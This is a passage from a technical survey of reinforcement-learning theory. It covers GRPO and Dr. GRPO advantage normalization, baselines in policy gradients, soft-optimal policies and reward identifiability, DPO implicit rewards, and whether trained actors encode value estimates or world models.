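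An observer who knew the outcome could calculate V(s) from the weight of a single update. But the actor's training adds up many updates, and V(s) cancels as a baseline only in their average, so some of its effect can remain in the actor's parameters, particularly when the step size is large. Even so, the objective has no term that improves when the actor's features predict V(s) more accurately.

A common method for training language models omits the critic and makes the weights depend on the success rate in a different way. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) samples a group of answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. If a fraction p of the answers is correct, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). A correct answer then has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p), and a wrong one has an advantage of −√(p/(1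 − p)). For groups of eight, the weights are:

| Correct answers | Correct, mean only | Wrong, mean only | Correct, GRPO | Wrong, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 0.875 | −0.125 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | −1 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.125 | −0.875 | 0.38 | −2.65 |

The weight of a correct answer again indicates the success rate, unless all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong. In both cases every advantage is zero, and the group has no effect on the actor. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) estimates that this happens in 44% of groups of eight on a set of 215,608 mathematics problems.

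Dividing by the standard deviation within each prompt also discards differences between prompts in the size of the reward gap, which normalization across a batch would keep. With two answers per prompt, rewards of 10 and 8, 3 and 1, or 10 and 0 all become +1 and −1. *CoRPO* (2025) describes a related problem with graded rewards, where subtracting the group mean gives a wrong answer a positive advantage if the other answers are worse, so the actor becomes more likely to produce that wrong answer.

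### The dispute over GRPO's division

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that GRPO should not divide by the standard deviation. This division gives extra weight to prompts that the model almost always or almost never solves, which they call a difficulty bias. The division does not follow from the policy gradient, since it rescales each prompt's contribution by a different amount. They also object to dividing each answer's loss by its length, because this penalizes long wrong answers less per token than short ones. Their variant, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), omits both divisions.

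This extra weight is relative to GRPO without the division by the standard deviation. Bay and Yearick prove that a prompt's whole GRPO update equals the group's standard deviation multiplied by the difference between the average ∇log π of its correct answers and that of its wrong ones. If those differences are equally large across groups, an evenly split group still produces the largest update, and a group with one correct answer in eight produces one about 66% as large, compared with 44% without the division. For large groups, they note, the division amounts to maximizing the average of 2 arcsin √p instead of the average success rate p, so a gain of one percentage point counts for more near 0% or 100% than near 50%.

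Liu and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems using both methods. With Dr. GRPO, answers no longer kept getting longer without a matching gain in reward, and wrong answers became much shorter. Because they removed the length term and the standard deviation together, and the main benefit was in length, the result supports their objection to the length term more than their objection to the standard deviation. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that when only one answer in the group is correct, dropping the division by the standard deviation shrinks the advantages by a factor of about 3 for groups of eight and up to about 10 for groups of 64 to 128. The two methods therefore have different effective step sizes when compared at the same learning rate.

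Some evidence supports keeping the division. Bay and Yearick simulated 6,000 prompts, each with a single adjustable parameter, and found that GRPO improved the hardest prompts while Dr. GRPO stalled on them. The simulation leaves out how learning one problem affects a language model's answers to others. Whether the extra weight on hard prompts is a flaw depends partly on whether the aim is a high average success rate or progress on problems the model rarely solves.

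### Baselines that change what the actor learns

Baselines affect more than noise, although textbooks usually present them as a way to reduce it, as *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) does. Researchers still design baselines for this purpose. For example, *The Optimal Token Baseline* (2026) derives the baseline that minimizes the gradient's variance, which is an average of the rewards weighted by the squared length of each answer's ∇log π.

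In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) compared baselines that produce equally noisy updates. Their agent chose repeatedly among three actions with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. They calculated the baseline that minimizes the variance of the updates, then raised or lowered it by 0.5, both of which increase the variance by the same amount. With the higher baseline, all 15 runs ended with the best action. With the lower one, some runs settled on the action worth 0.7.

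The cause is the sign of the reward minus the baseline. When the baseline is low, most actions appear better than expected, so the agent becomes more likely to repeat whatever it tries. A high baseline makes most actions appear worse than expected, so the agent keeps trying others. Chung and colleagues also proved that in some three-action problems, the baseline with the lowest variance can leave the agent permanently on a worse action, while a noisier baseline leads to the best action with probability 1.

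They also tested the idea in a grid of four rooms. The rooms next to the starting room had goals worth 0.3 and 0.6, and the farthest room had a goal worth 1. Lower baselines tended to make the policy settle early on worse routes. With the lowest one, the agent eventually couldn't reach any goal within the time limit. With higher baselines, the agent usually earned more, though it didn't fully converge to the best route.

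*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (Mei et al., 2023) explains why V(s) in particular makes a good baseline. Suppose the policy has come to strongly favor a mediocre action. V(s) is then close to that action's reward, so the action's advantage is nearly zero and taking it again hardly changes the policy. Without a baseline, and with positive rewards, each repetition makes the action more probable, and the agent may never try the others again. Mei and colleagues proved that the value baseline guarantees eventual convergence to the best policy, even though the variance of the updates is unbounded with or without it. Convergence can be very slow. In one simulation, an agent that started with a strong preference for an action worth 0.95 took about eight million updates to switch to one worth 0.97.

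Both groups studied the natural policy gradient, which in these problems divides each update by the probability of the action taken, so rare actions have a very large influence. Mei and colleagues also assumed that the baseline was the true V(s). PPO uses a learned critic, neural networks and clipped updates, so these proofs don't show how often its actors settle on worse actions because of a poor baseline.

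They do show that V(s) can affect which policy the actor ends up with, even though it cancels from the expected gradient, partly because an altered policy collects different data. But V(s) can affect the policy without the actor storing an estimate of return. In the three-action problem, the policy consisted of one adjustable number per action. A run that settled on the action worth 0.7 ended with a strong preference for it, and neither the baseline nor the reward can be read from that preference.

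## Can the value function be recovered from a trained policy?

A policy's action probabilities can show how much better one action is than another, but not how much return the agent can expect in a state. This is true even of an ideal policy trained with an entropy bonus, whose probabilities follow an exact formula. An observer needs further information, usually the rewards, to recover the value function.

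### The soft-optimal identity

A policy is soft-optimal if it maximizes expected return plus α times its entropy, which is the objective of soft actor-critic. Q then includes the entropy bonuses for later choices, and V also includes the bonus for the current one. Like an actor that matches soft actor-critic's target exactly, a soft-optimal policy makes Q(s,a) − α log π(a|s) equal to V(s) for every action. If this quantity were larger for one action than for another, moving a little probability to the first would raise the objective. Rearranging gives

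log π(a|s) = (Q(s,a) − V(s))/α

Because the probabilities add up to 1, V(s) must equal α log Σₐ exp(Q(s,a)/α). With α = 1, the rich and poor states look like this:

| State | Q values | Soft V | Probabilities | Log-probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | 10 and 8 | 10.13 | 0.881 and 0.119 | −0.13 and −2.13 |
| Poor | 3 and 1 | 3.13 | 0.881 and 0.119 | −0.13 and −2.13 |

An observer who knows α can multiply the log-probabilities by it to get the advantages, which are both negative because the soft V includes the bonus for the current choice. The probabilities contain no information about the values of 10.13 and 3.13. Without α, even the size of the advantages is uncertain.

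### Recovering values when the rewards are known

In a deterministic environment, Q(s,a) is the reward r plus γV(s′), where s′ is the next state. Substituting this into the identity gives

V(s) − γV(s′) = r − α log π(a|s)

Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues (2017), in *Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning*, call this property consistency and extend it to whole paths. The right-hand side contains only the reward and the action's probability, so anyone who knows both can calculate how value changes at each step. If the path reaches the end of the episode, where V is zero, the changes add up to the starting state's value.

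At the fork with doors to the rich and poor states, with α = 1 and no discounting, a soft-optimal agent takes the left door about 99.9% of the time. Two very different routes give the same value for the fork:

| Route | Total reward | Sum of −log π | V at the fork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left door, first action | 10 | 0.13 | 10.13 |
| Right door, second action | 1 | 9.13 | 10.13 |

The second route yields much less reward, but the policy takes it so rarely that the log-probabilities exactly offset the difference. Nachum and colleagues also proved the converse, that if a policy and a value function satisfy the equation for every state and action, both are soft-optimal. When transitions are random, the equation uses the average of V over the possible next states instead of V(s′).

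This calculation doesn't show that the actor contains V, because the observer supplied the rewards. Given the rewards and access to the environment, anyone can estimate the value of any policy by running it and averaging the returns. The only difference soft-optimality makes is that a single path is enough, even one the policy would almost never take.

Nachum and colleagues designed a network that outputs Q-values, from which the algorithm calculates both the action probabilities and V. Training penalizes violations of the consistency equation, which includes the rewards, so the penalty affects the level of the Q-values as well as the differences between them. They describe this as an actor that serves as its own critic. The actors in PPO and soft actor-critic have no such constraint. If a PPO actor chooses among discrete actions, the softmax function converts its raw outputs, called logits,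 into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Adding 100 to every logit in a state changes neither the probabilities nor PPO's objective, which depends on the logits only through the probabilities.

### Many value functions for one policy

Without the rewards, the observer can't recover even the differences in value between states. Reward shaping lowers every value in state s by Φ(s) but doesn't change the advantages. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that shaping preserves the optimal policies for any function Φ. Shaping and multiplying all rewards by a positive number are the only changes guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies without further assumptions about the environment.

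Two agents can also behave the same way throughout learning while their value estimates differ. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora compared an agent that receives shaping rewards with one that instead starts with its Q-values raised by Φ(s). Their Q-values differ, but they make the same updates, and for a broad class of policies an observer could not tell them apart by their behaviour.

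Inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer an agent's rewards from its behaviour, has made the extent of this ambiguity precise. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, start with a policy that gives every action some probability and choose any value function v at all. They prove that exactly one reward function makes the policy soft-optimal with v as its value function:

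r(s,a) = α log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

For example, the observer of the fork could decide that the poor state is worth 100 and that the fork and the rich state are worth 0. The formula then gives these rewards:

| Action | Original reward | Alternative reward |
|---|---|---|
| Left door | 0 | −0.001 |
| Right door | 0 | −107 |
| Rich state, first and second action | 10 and 8 | −0.13 and −2.13 |
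| Poor state, first and second action | 3 and 1 | 99.87 and 97.87 |

The same policy is soft-optimal for both sets of rewards. Under the alternative rewards, the agent avoids the right door because walking through it carries a penalty of 107, even though the state behind it has by far the highest value. An observer who inferred from the agent's preference for the left door that the rich state has a higher value would be wrong.

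Cao and colleagues explain the result by counting: with n states and k actions, there are nk rewards, but the policy has only n(k − 1) independent probabilities, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. That leaves n unknowns, one value per state. Economists had found the same ambiguity earlier. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces it to work by Magnac and Thesmar in 2002 on models of people's choices over time. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates it as a condition on advantages. A change to the rewards preserves the soft-optimal behaviour exactly when the policy's actions have zero advantage under a reward function consisting of the change alone.

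More sophisticated calculations on the policy's probabilities can't remove this ambiguity. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that anything computed from an ambiguous object inherits its ambiguity. If two reward functions produce the same policy, every quantity computed from that policy alone is the same for both, even if their value functions differ.

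A second policy can help distinguish the two sets of rewards. Suppose another soft-optimal agent has the same rewards as the first but a γ of 0.5. Under the original rewards, it takes the left door about 97% of the time, because the difference of 7 between the two states counts for only 3.5. Under the alternative rewards, it almost never takes the right door, because it still loses the 107 immediately but counts the 100 at half weight. Cao and colleagues prove that observing two agents with different discount rates or environments determines the rewards up to a constant, provided the actions affect the next state in sufficiently varied ways. One agent can be enough if its episodes have a fixed length, because its behaviour changes as the end approaches. This also requires rewards that don't depend on time, a known reward at the end, and actions with sufficiently varied effects.

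Policies trained without an entropy bonus reveal much less. If an agent always takes one action in each state, an observer learns at most that no other action is better. Cao and colleagues note that a constant reward would explain any such policy, because it makes every action optimal.

Researchers who train an actor normally know its rewards, so they don't need to infer them. But to find out whether the actor represents V, they have to look inside the network.

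### Logits as accumulated advantages

So far the policy has been at its optimum. During training, the logits also depend on how the policy got there. The simplest case is a policy with a separate adjustable logit θ(s,a) for each action in each state, trained with exact advantages and no entropy bonus. Agarwal and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, give its ordinary gradient as

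∂J/∂θ(s,a) = d(s) π(a|s) A(s,a)/(1 − γ)

where J is the expected return and d(s) is the share of time, with later steps discounted, that the agent spends in state s. The natural policy gradient corrects this for how strongly each weight affects the action probabilities. It multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, F = E[∇log π (∇log π)ᵀ].

To see the effect, multiply F by the list of all advantages. Raising the logit of action b by one unit changes log π(a|s) by 1 − π(b|s) if b is the same action as a, and by −π(b|s) otherwise. Changing every logit by its advantage therefore changes log π(a|s) by A(s,a) minus the average advantage in the state, which is zero. So F times the advantages is E[∇log π · A], which is the ordinary gradient times (1 − γ). Multiplying the ordinary gradient by the inverse of F therefore gives A/(1 − γ), and with a step size of η the update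 is

θ_new = θ_old + ηA/(1 − γ), or π_new ∝ π_old exp(ηA/(1 − γ))

After many updates, each logit is its starting value plus η/(1 − γ) times the sum of all the advantages the action has had. V cancels from the difference between two logits, which grows at each step in proportion to the difference in Q. If η/(1 − γ) is 0.1 and the logits start equal, the results are:

| Difference in Q | Updates | Difference in logits | Probability of better action |
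|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 2 | 88% |
| 0.4 | 50 | 2 | 88% |
| 2 | 50 | 10 | 99.995% |

A logit difference of 2 could therefore result from short training on a choice that matters a lot or long training on one that matters little. Only the first row happens to match the soft-optimal policy for α = 1. The sum also includes advantages calculated under earlier policies. If the agent initially played badly in a room, the door to that room had low advantages then, and they remain in the door's logit after the agent has learned to play well there.

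With an entropy bonus, the logits can stop changing at finite values, because the update adds a multiple of Q − α log π − V, which is zero once the soft-optimal identity holds. Agarwal and colleagues note that without the bonus, the logits must grow without limit for the policy to approach a deterministic optimal policy.

With the ordinary gradient, the difference in logits also depends on how often the agent visits the state. As the agent at the fork learns to take the left door, it visits the rich state more and the poor state less, so the logits separate faster in the rich state even though the difference in Q is 2 in both. The actor's confidence can be correlated with V because good policies tend to visit valuable states. An observer who applied the soft-optimal identity would mistake the larger logit difference in the rich state for a larger difference in Q.

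### Why real actors depart from the ideal

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) uses the term "behavioral misspecification" for applying a method of this kind to a policy that the assumed decision model didn't produce. This is usually the case with trained actors.

DDPG's actor outputs a single action, so it has no log-probabilities to convert. The noise added during training doesn't help, because the developers set its size and it doesn't depend on Q.

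PPO's actor outputs probabilities, but its entropy bonus is often small or absent, so there may be no useful α to multiply the log-probabilities by. Normalization and clipping also obscure how large the advantages were. Training stops after a fixed budget, whether or not the policy has converged. Because a neural network uses the same weights in many states, an update in one state also changes the logits in others, which wouldn't happen if a table stored separate logits for each state.

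*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) shows that any policy's soft value in a state equals α log Σₐ exp(Q(s,a)/α), the formula for an ideal policy, minus α times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policy and the softmax of its own Q-values. In the rich state with α = 1, a policy that picks each action half the time has a soft value of 9.69. The formula for an ideal policy gives 10.13, and the divergence of 0.43 accounts for the difference. Calculating the divergence requires Q, so an observer can't tell from the action probabilities alone how far the policy is from the ideal.

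### Is a language model secretly a Q-function?

A language model is a policy whose state is the text so far and whose action is the next token, a word or piece of a word. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, argue that a language model is always the optimal soft Q-function for some reward. They read the model's logits as Q-values, which makes its token probabilities exactly those of a soft-optimal policy, and then work backwards to a reward function for which those Q-values are correct.

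This is correct, but the construction is of the same kind as in Cao and colleagues' theorem, and it works for an untrained model with random weights. It doesn't show that the model estimates how well its answers will score on a reward that anyone chose. Rafailov and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting reward may be badly behaved, and that adding a constant to all the logits changes the Q-function but not the policy. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2026) uses the soft-optimal identity more cautiously, to motivate looking for value in hidden states and not to prove that it is there.

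The claim has more content for models trained with direct preference optimization (DPO). This method takes pairs of answers to the same prompt, one of which people preferred, and adjusts the model directly, without a separate reward model or critic. It assumes a penalty with weight β for departing from a reference model, usually the model before this training. The soft-optimal identity then becomes

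β log[π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)] = r(s,a) + V(s′) − V(s)

The left-hand side is the token's implicit reward. Summing it over an answer's tokens cancels every V except V(prompt), leaving the answer's total reward minus V(prompt). Both answers in a pair share the same prompt, so V(prompt) cancels when they are compared, and DPO never trains the model to estimate it. According to Rafailov and colleagues, DPO fits an optimal advantage function for some reward, and how closely this matches the advantage under the true reward depends on the training data.

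"From r to Q*: Your Language Model is Secretly a Q-Function" tested the idea on a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained to summarize Reddit posts. In one example, the researchers changed a correct summary so that a job offer of 38k became 250k and an entry-level position became a management position. The implicit reward singled out the incorrect tokens and changed little elsewhere, although training had compared only whole summaries. The paper describes this evidence as qualitative.

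They also used beam search, which keeps several partial answers at each step and extends the most probable ones. Keeping five raised the model's win rate, the share of its summaries that GPT-4 preferred to the human-preferred ones, by 10–15%. With more than five, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell, which they interpret as over-optimizing a learned reward. The gain fits their account, but it would also appear in any model whose more probable answers tend to be better.

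The level of the implicit reward doesn't measure quality. When training started from a model fine-tuned on the summaries, the implicit rewards of both preferred and rejected summaries fell, while the gap between them grew. Rafailov and colleagues show that some decline is unavoidable, because the average implicit reward over the reference model's own tokens is zero at the start and negative once the trained model differs from the reference model.

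### How well the implicit reward generalizes

*Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the implicit reward still ranks answers correctly when they differ from those in training. It compared the implicit reward with an explicit reward model, which applies one added linear layer to the language model's hidden activations to calculate a score. Both started from the same language models and used the same preference data and loss function.

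In the simplest test, the models learned to prefer four answers agreeing with a statement over four disagreeing with it. The explicit and implicit models both ranked these answers perfectly. When Razin and colleagues paraphrased the answers, the explicit models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit models ranked only about 2% correctly. Guessing would give 50%, so the implicit models had learned something that reversed the ranking.

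This happens because raising the probability of one token lowers the probability of others that would fit in the same place, including those with a similar meaning. Razin and colleagues prove a simple case in which answers are one token long and only the model's final layer is trained. Training on a pair of tokens then changes only the logits of those two, so the difference in implicit reward between two tokens absent from training stays at zero. The explicit model can still rank new tokens correctly if their hidden activations resemble those of tokens in the training data.

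In a larger comparison, they trained six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on either general chat or mathematics. The table shows how often each type ranked the better answer higher:

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Similar chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Paraphrased or translated chat | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
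| Mathematics | Similar mathematics | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The implicit reward fell furthest behind the explicit reward when the wording changed but the subject stayed the same. It did better than the explicit reward when models trained on chat had to judge mathematics and code.

An implicit reward model can learn to recognize good answers without learning to produce them, so its weakness doesn't seem to come from having to learn both. Razin and colleagues tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start, which are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit model ranked 99.3% of the test pairs correctly, compared with 98.0% for the explicit model, but didn't generate a single correct route. Ranking requires only that the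 probability of a correct answer rise relative to the reference model. A hundredfold increase from one in a billion gives a clear reward signal, but the model will still almost never produce the answer.

These results don't contradict the soft-optimal identity, which guarantees a Q-function only for some reward. They show that when answers are reworded, the reward implied by the probabilities can differ sharply from the preferences the model was trained on. In the tests, models trained on preference pairs ranked complete answers, so the results don't measure how well a PPO actor's probabilities match its critic's estimates. The explicit models did better on reworded answers, which suggests that hidden activations can support a more general judgement of quality than output probabilities do. But training also changed the layers that produce the activations, so the original language models may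 not have encoded that judgement.

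## Does acting well require an estimate of return?

Acting well does not generally require an estimate of return. In some tasks the best action is easy to find even though its value is very hard to calculate. There are also tasks in which an actor that knew only the value of its situation would act badly. An actor that has to weigh a possible gain against what it could lose does need something that varies with return, but a learned rule can still replace an explicit estimate.

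### Simple policies with complicated values

*Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning* (Feng and Zhong, 2023) constructs a task in which an agent works through a logic circuit made of AND, OR and NOT gates. Every gate's output starts out unknown. At each step the agent picks a gate, and the environment fills in that gate's output if its inputs are known. The agent earns a reward only if the final gate outputs 1.

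To get any reward on offer, the agent only has to work through the gates in order. It doesn't need to know what the circuit will output, because it can't change the output. The value of the starting state depends on whether the circuit outputs 1, so calculating that value means evaluating the whole circuit. This problem is P-complete, meaning it is among the hardest that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and most researchers believe parallel computation can't speed it up much. A neural network with a fixed number of layers computes in parallel. Feng and Zhong prove that such a network, with a width that grows only polynomially, can represent the optimal policy, but that it can't represent the optimal value function if a standard conjecture in complexity theory holds.

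The proof concerns exact values as circuits grow without limit, whereas a trained critic only has to approximate. Feng and Zhong also trained agents with TD3 on four simulated robot tasks, then fitted new networks of several sizes to the agents' policies and Q-values. The networks made larger errors on Q than on the policy, relative to how much each quantity varied, in every task and at every size. The trained agents stood in for optimal ones, so the test doesn't measure how complicated the true optimum is.

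Policies can be complex. Dong, Luo and Ma (2019), in *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe a task whose state is a number between 0 and 1, written in binary. Each step drops the first digit and shifts the others one place to the left, and the reward is roughly the first digit. One of the two actions also flips the digit at position H + 1, where H is 1/(1 − γ). The flip raises or lowers the reward many steps later, so the optimal policy is to flip the digit if it is 0 and leave it alone if it is 1. That digit alternates rapidly as the state rises from 0 to 1, and with γ at 0.9 the optimal policy has 2,048 separate pieces. Dong and colleagues prove that a policy network of fixed depth needs a width exponential in H to come close to the best reward.

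The optimal value function in this task is even more complicated. It depends on every digit, and its graph is a fractal. With two actions, a policy that picks the action with the higher Q-value has at most twice as many linear pieces as the Q-function, and it can have far fewer.

### The assembly line in numbers

The assembly-line example shows why the features that suit a critic can be useless to an actor. Suppose the agent earns 1 for each correct decision and 0 for each mistake, with no discounting. As before, accepting a defective part ends the episode. If the agent decides correctly from then on, the values are:

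| Parts left | Current part | Q of accepting | Q of rejecting | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Good | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | Defective | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | Good | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | Defective | 0 | 1 | 1 |

V is the number of parts left. A critic that compresses its input as far as possible therefore treats the first two rows as one situation and the last two as another. An actor instead needs to group the two rows with good parts together and the two rows with defective parts together.

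An actor that received only the critic's ideal features could not tell good parts from defective ones. According to Garcin and colleagues, its best response is to reject every part, so that the episode never ends early. This is correct if half the parts are defective, in which case the actor earns half the maximum return. If defects are rare and few parts are left, accepting every part is better. With a defect rate of 20% and three parts left, accepting all three earns about 1.95 on average, and rejecting all three earns 0.6. An actor that can see the defects earns 3.

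The number of parts left affects the actor's training. Accepting a defective part lowers the return by 3 when three parts are left and by 1 when one is left, so the mistake produces a larger negative advantage when it happens earlier. But it is a mistake in both cases, so an actor that has learned to avoid it no longer needs the number of parts left.

### Critics that see more than their actors

In some systems, such as the study-topic recommender EVOL, the critic receives information that the actor doesn't. Suppose a coin toss hidden from the actor decides at the start of each episode whether every reward is doubled, so that a state is worth either 5 or 10. A critic that receives the result can estimate each value correctly. The actor can't compute that estimate, however large its network is, but it can still choose the best action every time, because doubling every reward doesn't change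 which action is best.

In *Optimistic critics can empower small actors*, Mastikhina, Sreenivas and Castro (2025) trained soft actor-critic with two-thirds of the actor's inputs set to zero, while the critics received all of them. Performance fell, but it partly recovered when training used the mean of the two critics' estimates instead of the lower one. They also cite an agent for the racing video game Gran Turismo that Vasco and colleagues (2024) describe as superhuman. Its actor received less information than its critic so that its inputs would be closer to a human player's.

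This kind of training has some theoretical support. *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2025) shows that when a better-informed critic supplies the advantages, their typical error is at most twice the critic's own error.

These cases show that an actor can act well without being able to reproduce its critic's estimate, but it may still have an estimate of its own. The actor in the coin example could represent the average value of 7.5, the best estimate available from its observations.

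### Smaller actors

If choosing actions is much easier than estimating return, a small actor should be able to learn from a large critic. *Honey, I Shrunk The Actor* (2021) reported that actors could be made 70–97% smaller than the standard ones with no loss of performance, although not for every combination of algorithm and task.

Mastikhina and colleagues found that soft actor-critic's performance declined in all their simulated control tasks as they shrank the actor and kept the critics at full size. They reduced the actor's two hidden layers from 256 units each to 128, 32 or 8, which left about 32%, 5% or 1% of its weights.

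Limited capacity doesn't seem to be the main reason small actors perform worse. A full-size actor also did worse when it trained on data collected by a smaller one. The smallest actor generally improved when it trained on a full-size actor's data, especially in the tasks where shrinking the actor had hurt performance most. Small actors varied their actions less and apparently explored less, and their critics underestimated returns. Using the mean or maximum of the two critics' estimates instead of the minimum improved the small actors' performance considerably, and in some tasks raised it above the full-size baseline. These effects were weaker when the agents learned from images.

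An actor may therefore need more capacity to find a good policy than to carry it out. This qualifies the claim that the actor's task is simple, but it is weak evidence that actors use the extra capacity to estimate return. Network size is also a poor guide to whether they do, because even a very small network could represent the value in the assembly line example, which is a count of parts.

### When the best action depends on what is at stake

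The actor on the assembly line can ignore the number of parts left only because it sees defects perfectly. Suppose its camera is blurred, so that it knows only the probability q that the current part is defective. Write V′ for the expected reward from the parts still to come. Rejecting is correct with probability q and always keeps V′. Accepting earns 1 and keeps V′ if the part is good, and otherwise earns nothing and ends the episode:

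- Expected return from rejecting: q + V′
- Expected return from accepting: (1 − q)(1 + V′)

Accepting is better when q is below 1/(2 + V′). If V′ is 0, the actor should accept any part that is less than 50% likely to be defective. The limit falls to 25% if V′ is 2 and to 10% if V′ is 8. Two internal states are no longer enough, because the actor has to become more cautious as V′ grows.

An observer who knew the rewards could compute value from an optimal actor's policy by finding the probability q at which the actor switches from accepting to rejecting, since V′ = 1/q − 2. But the actor's network might store only a list of these thresholds, one for each number of parts left. A probe could predict V′ from the relevant threshold just as well as from an explicit estimate, because the threshold and V′ determine each other.

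An alternative with a known payoff has a similar effect. In a second task described by Feng and Zhong, the agent first chooses between taking a sure 0.5 and trying to solve a logic puzzle for a reward of 1. To solve the puzzle, it must find true and false values that make a formula true, and some formulas have no solution. The right first move depends on whether a solution exists, so finding that move is as hard as calculating the value (both problems are NP-complete). The circuit task would change in the same way if the agent could take 0.5 instead of starting. It should turn down the 0.5 only if the circuit outputs 1, so it would have to work out the output, which its original policy did not require.

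Planning is another reason to evaluate states. An agent that compares plans has to judge the states in which they end, unless it follows every plan to the end of the episode. Dong and colleagues prove that planning k steps ahead and then applying a Q-function can produce a policy with 2ᵏ times as many pieces as the Q-function. A simple estimate combined with planning can therefore replace a policy that would take a lot of memory to store directly. In their experiments a separate program did the planning, but some networks trained on the puzzle game Sokoban appear to have learned to plan internally.

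### What a general agent must know

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that sufficiently general agents must have learned how their environment works. In that paper, a world model is an approximation of the environment's transition probabilities, P(s′|s,a), the chance of reaching state s′ after action a in state s. The term is ambiguous, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that even a policy can count as containing a world model implicitly.

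Their theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states, all of which the agent can reach from one another, and with rules that don't change. The agent sees the state fully and doesn't randomize. It receives a goal as an input, and the goals can be sequences of up to n sub-goals or a choice between such sequences. For every goal of this kind, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The policy then determines an estimate of each transition probability P with an error of at most

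√(2P(1 − P)/((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If n is 101 and δ is 0.1, an observer can estimate a probability of 30% to within about 7 percentage points.

In the proof, an observer infers probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose a button opens a door 30% of the time. The agent can aim for the door to open at most k times in 100 presses or for it to open more than k times, and its first action commits it to one aim. A competent agent chooses the first aim when k is high and the second when k is low. The observer varies k and learns the probability from where the agent switches, much as the switch from accepting to rejecting reveals V′ on the blurred assembly line.

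Richens and colleagues tested a version of this procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and they became more accurate as the agents mastered longer goals. Richens and colleagues also proved that the result doesn't extend to agents whose goals concern only the next state, because such an agent's policy can be optimal without containing any information about the transition probabilities.

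*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomize, provided δ is below one half, and to agents that see only part of the state. When agents see only part of the state, the goals still refer to the hidden states, so an agent can achieve a goal without being able to tell. Cifuentes notes that an optimal agent wouldn't need to know the underlying world if its goals referred only to what it observes.

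A world model predicts what an action leads to without rating the outcome, so it isn't a value function, and the environments in the theorem have no rewards. Someone who has the model can calculate values by adding a reward function. But the theorem shows only that the policy determines the model, and Richens and colleagues state that it doesn't show that the agent uses the model, for example to plan.

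The proof does involve values. If achieving a goal earns a reward of 1 and there is no discounting, the goal's value is the best chance of achieving it, so the agent's choice between two goals reflects which has the higher value. The theorem applies to agents that can pursue a great many goals on request. The actors in DDPG, soft actor-critic and PPO usually learn from one reward function and don't receive a goal as an input, so the theorem doesn't establish what they must contain.

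### Learning the hidden state of a task

*When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) tested whether agents trained on a single reward learn the facts that good play depends on. Each task is a finite automaton, a machine that moves between a few states as it reads symbols. In the parity task, for example, the symbols are 0 and 1, and the state is whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. At each step, the agent chooses the symbol with probability one half, and otherwise the environment picks one at random. The agent sees every symbol and the time remaining, but never the state. It earns 1 if the automaton ends in an accepting state (an even count, for parity) and 0 otherwise.

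Because Allchin knew each automaton, he could calculate the best achievable success rate and express the agent's reward as a share of it. He also trained a linear probe to predict the automaton's current state from the network's activations. Most of the agents used a GRU, a network with a memory that it updates after each symbol. When he trained the same kind of network directly to predict the state, it learned to do this perfectly, so a failure under reinforcement learning wasn't due to a lack of capacity.

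He compared PPO with A2C (advantage actor-critic), a simpler algorithm that also uses a critic as a baseline. He either credited every action with the full final reward or gave earlier actions less. The second task asks whether a binary number, built up one digit at a time, is divisible by 3. The probe's gain is its accuracy minus that of always guessing the most common state:

| Training | Parity: share of best reward | Parity: probe's gain | Divisible by 3: share of best reward | Divisible by 3: probe's gain |
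|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | 0.67 | | 0.48 | |
| A2C, full credit | 0.66 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| A2C, less credit for earlier actions | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
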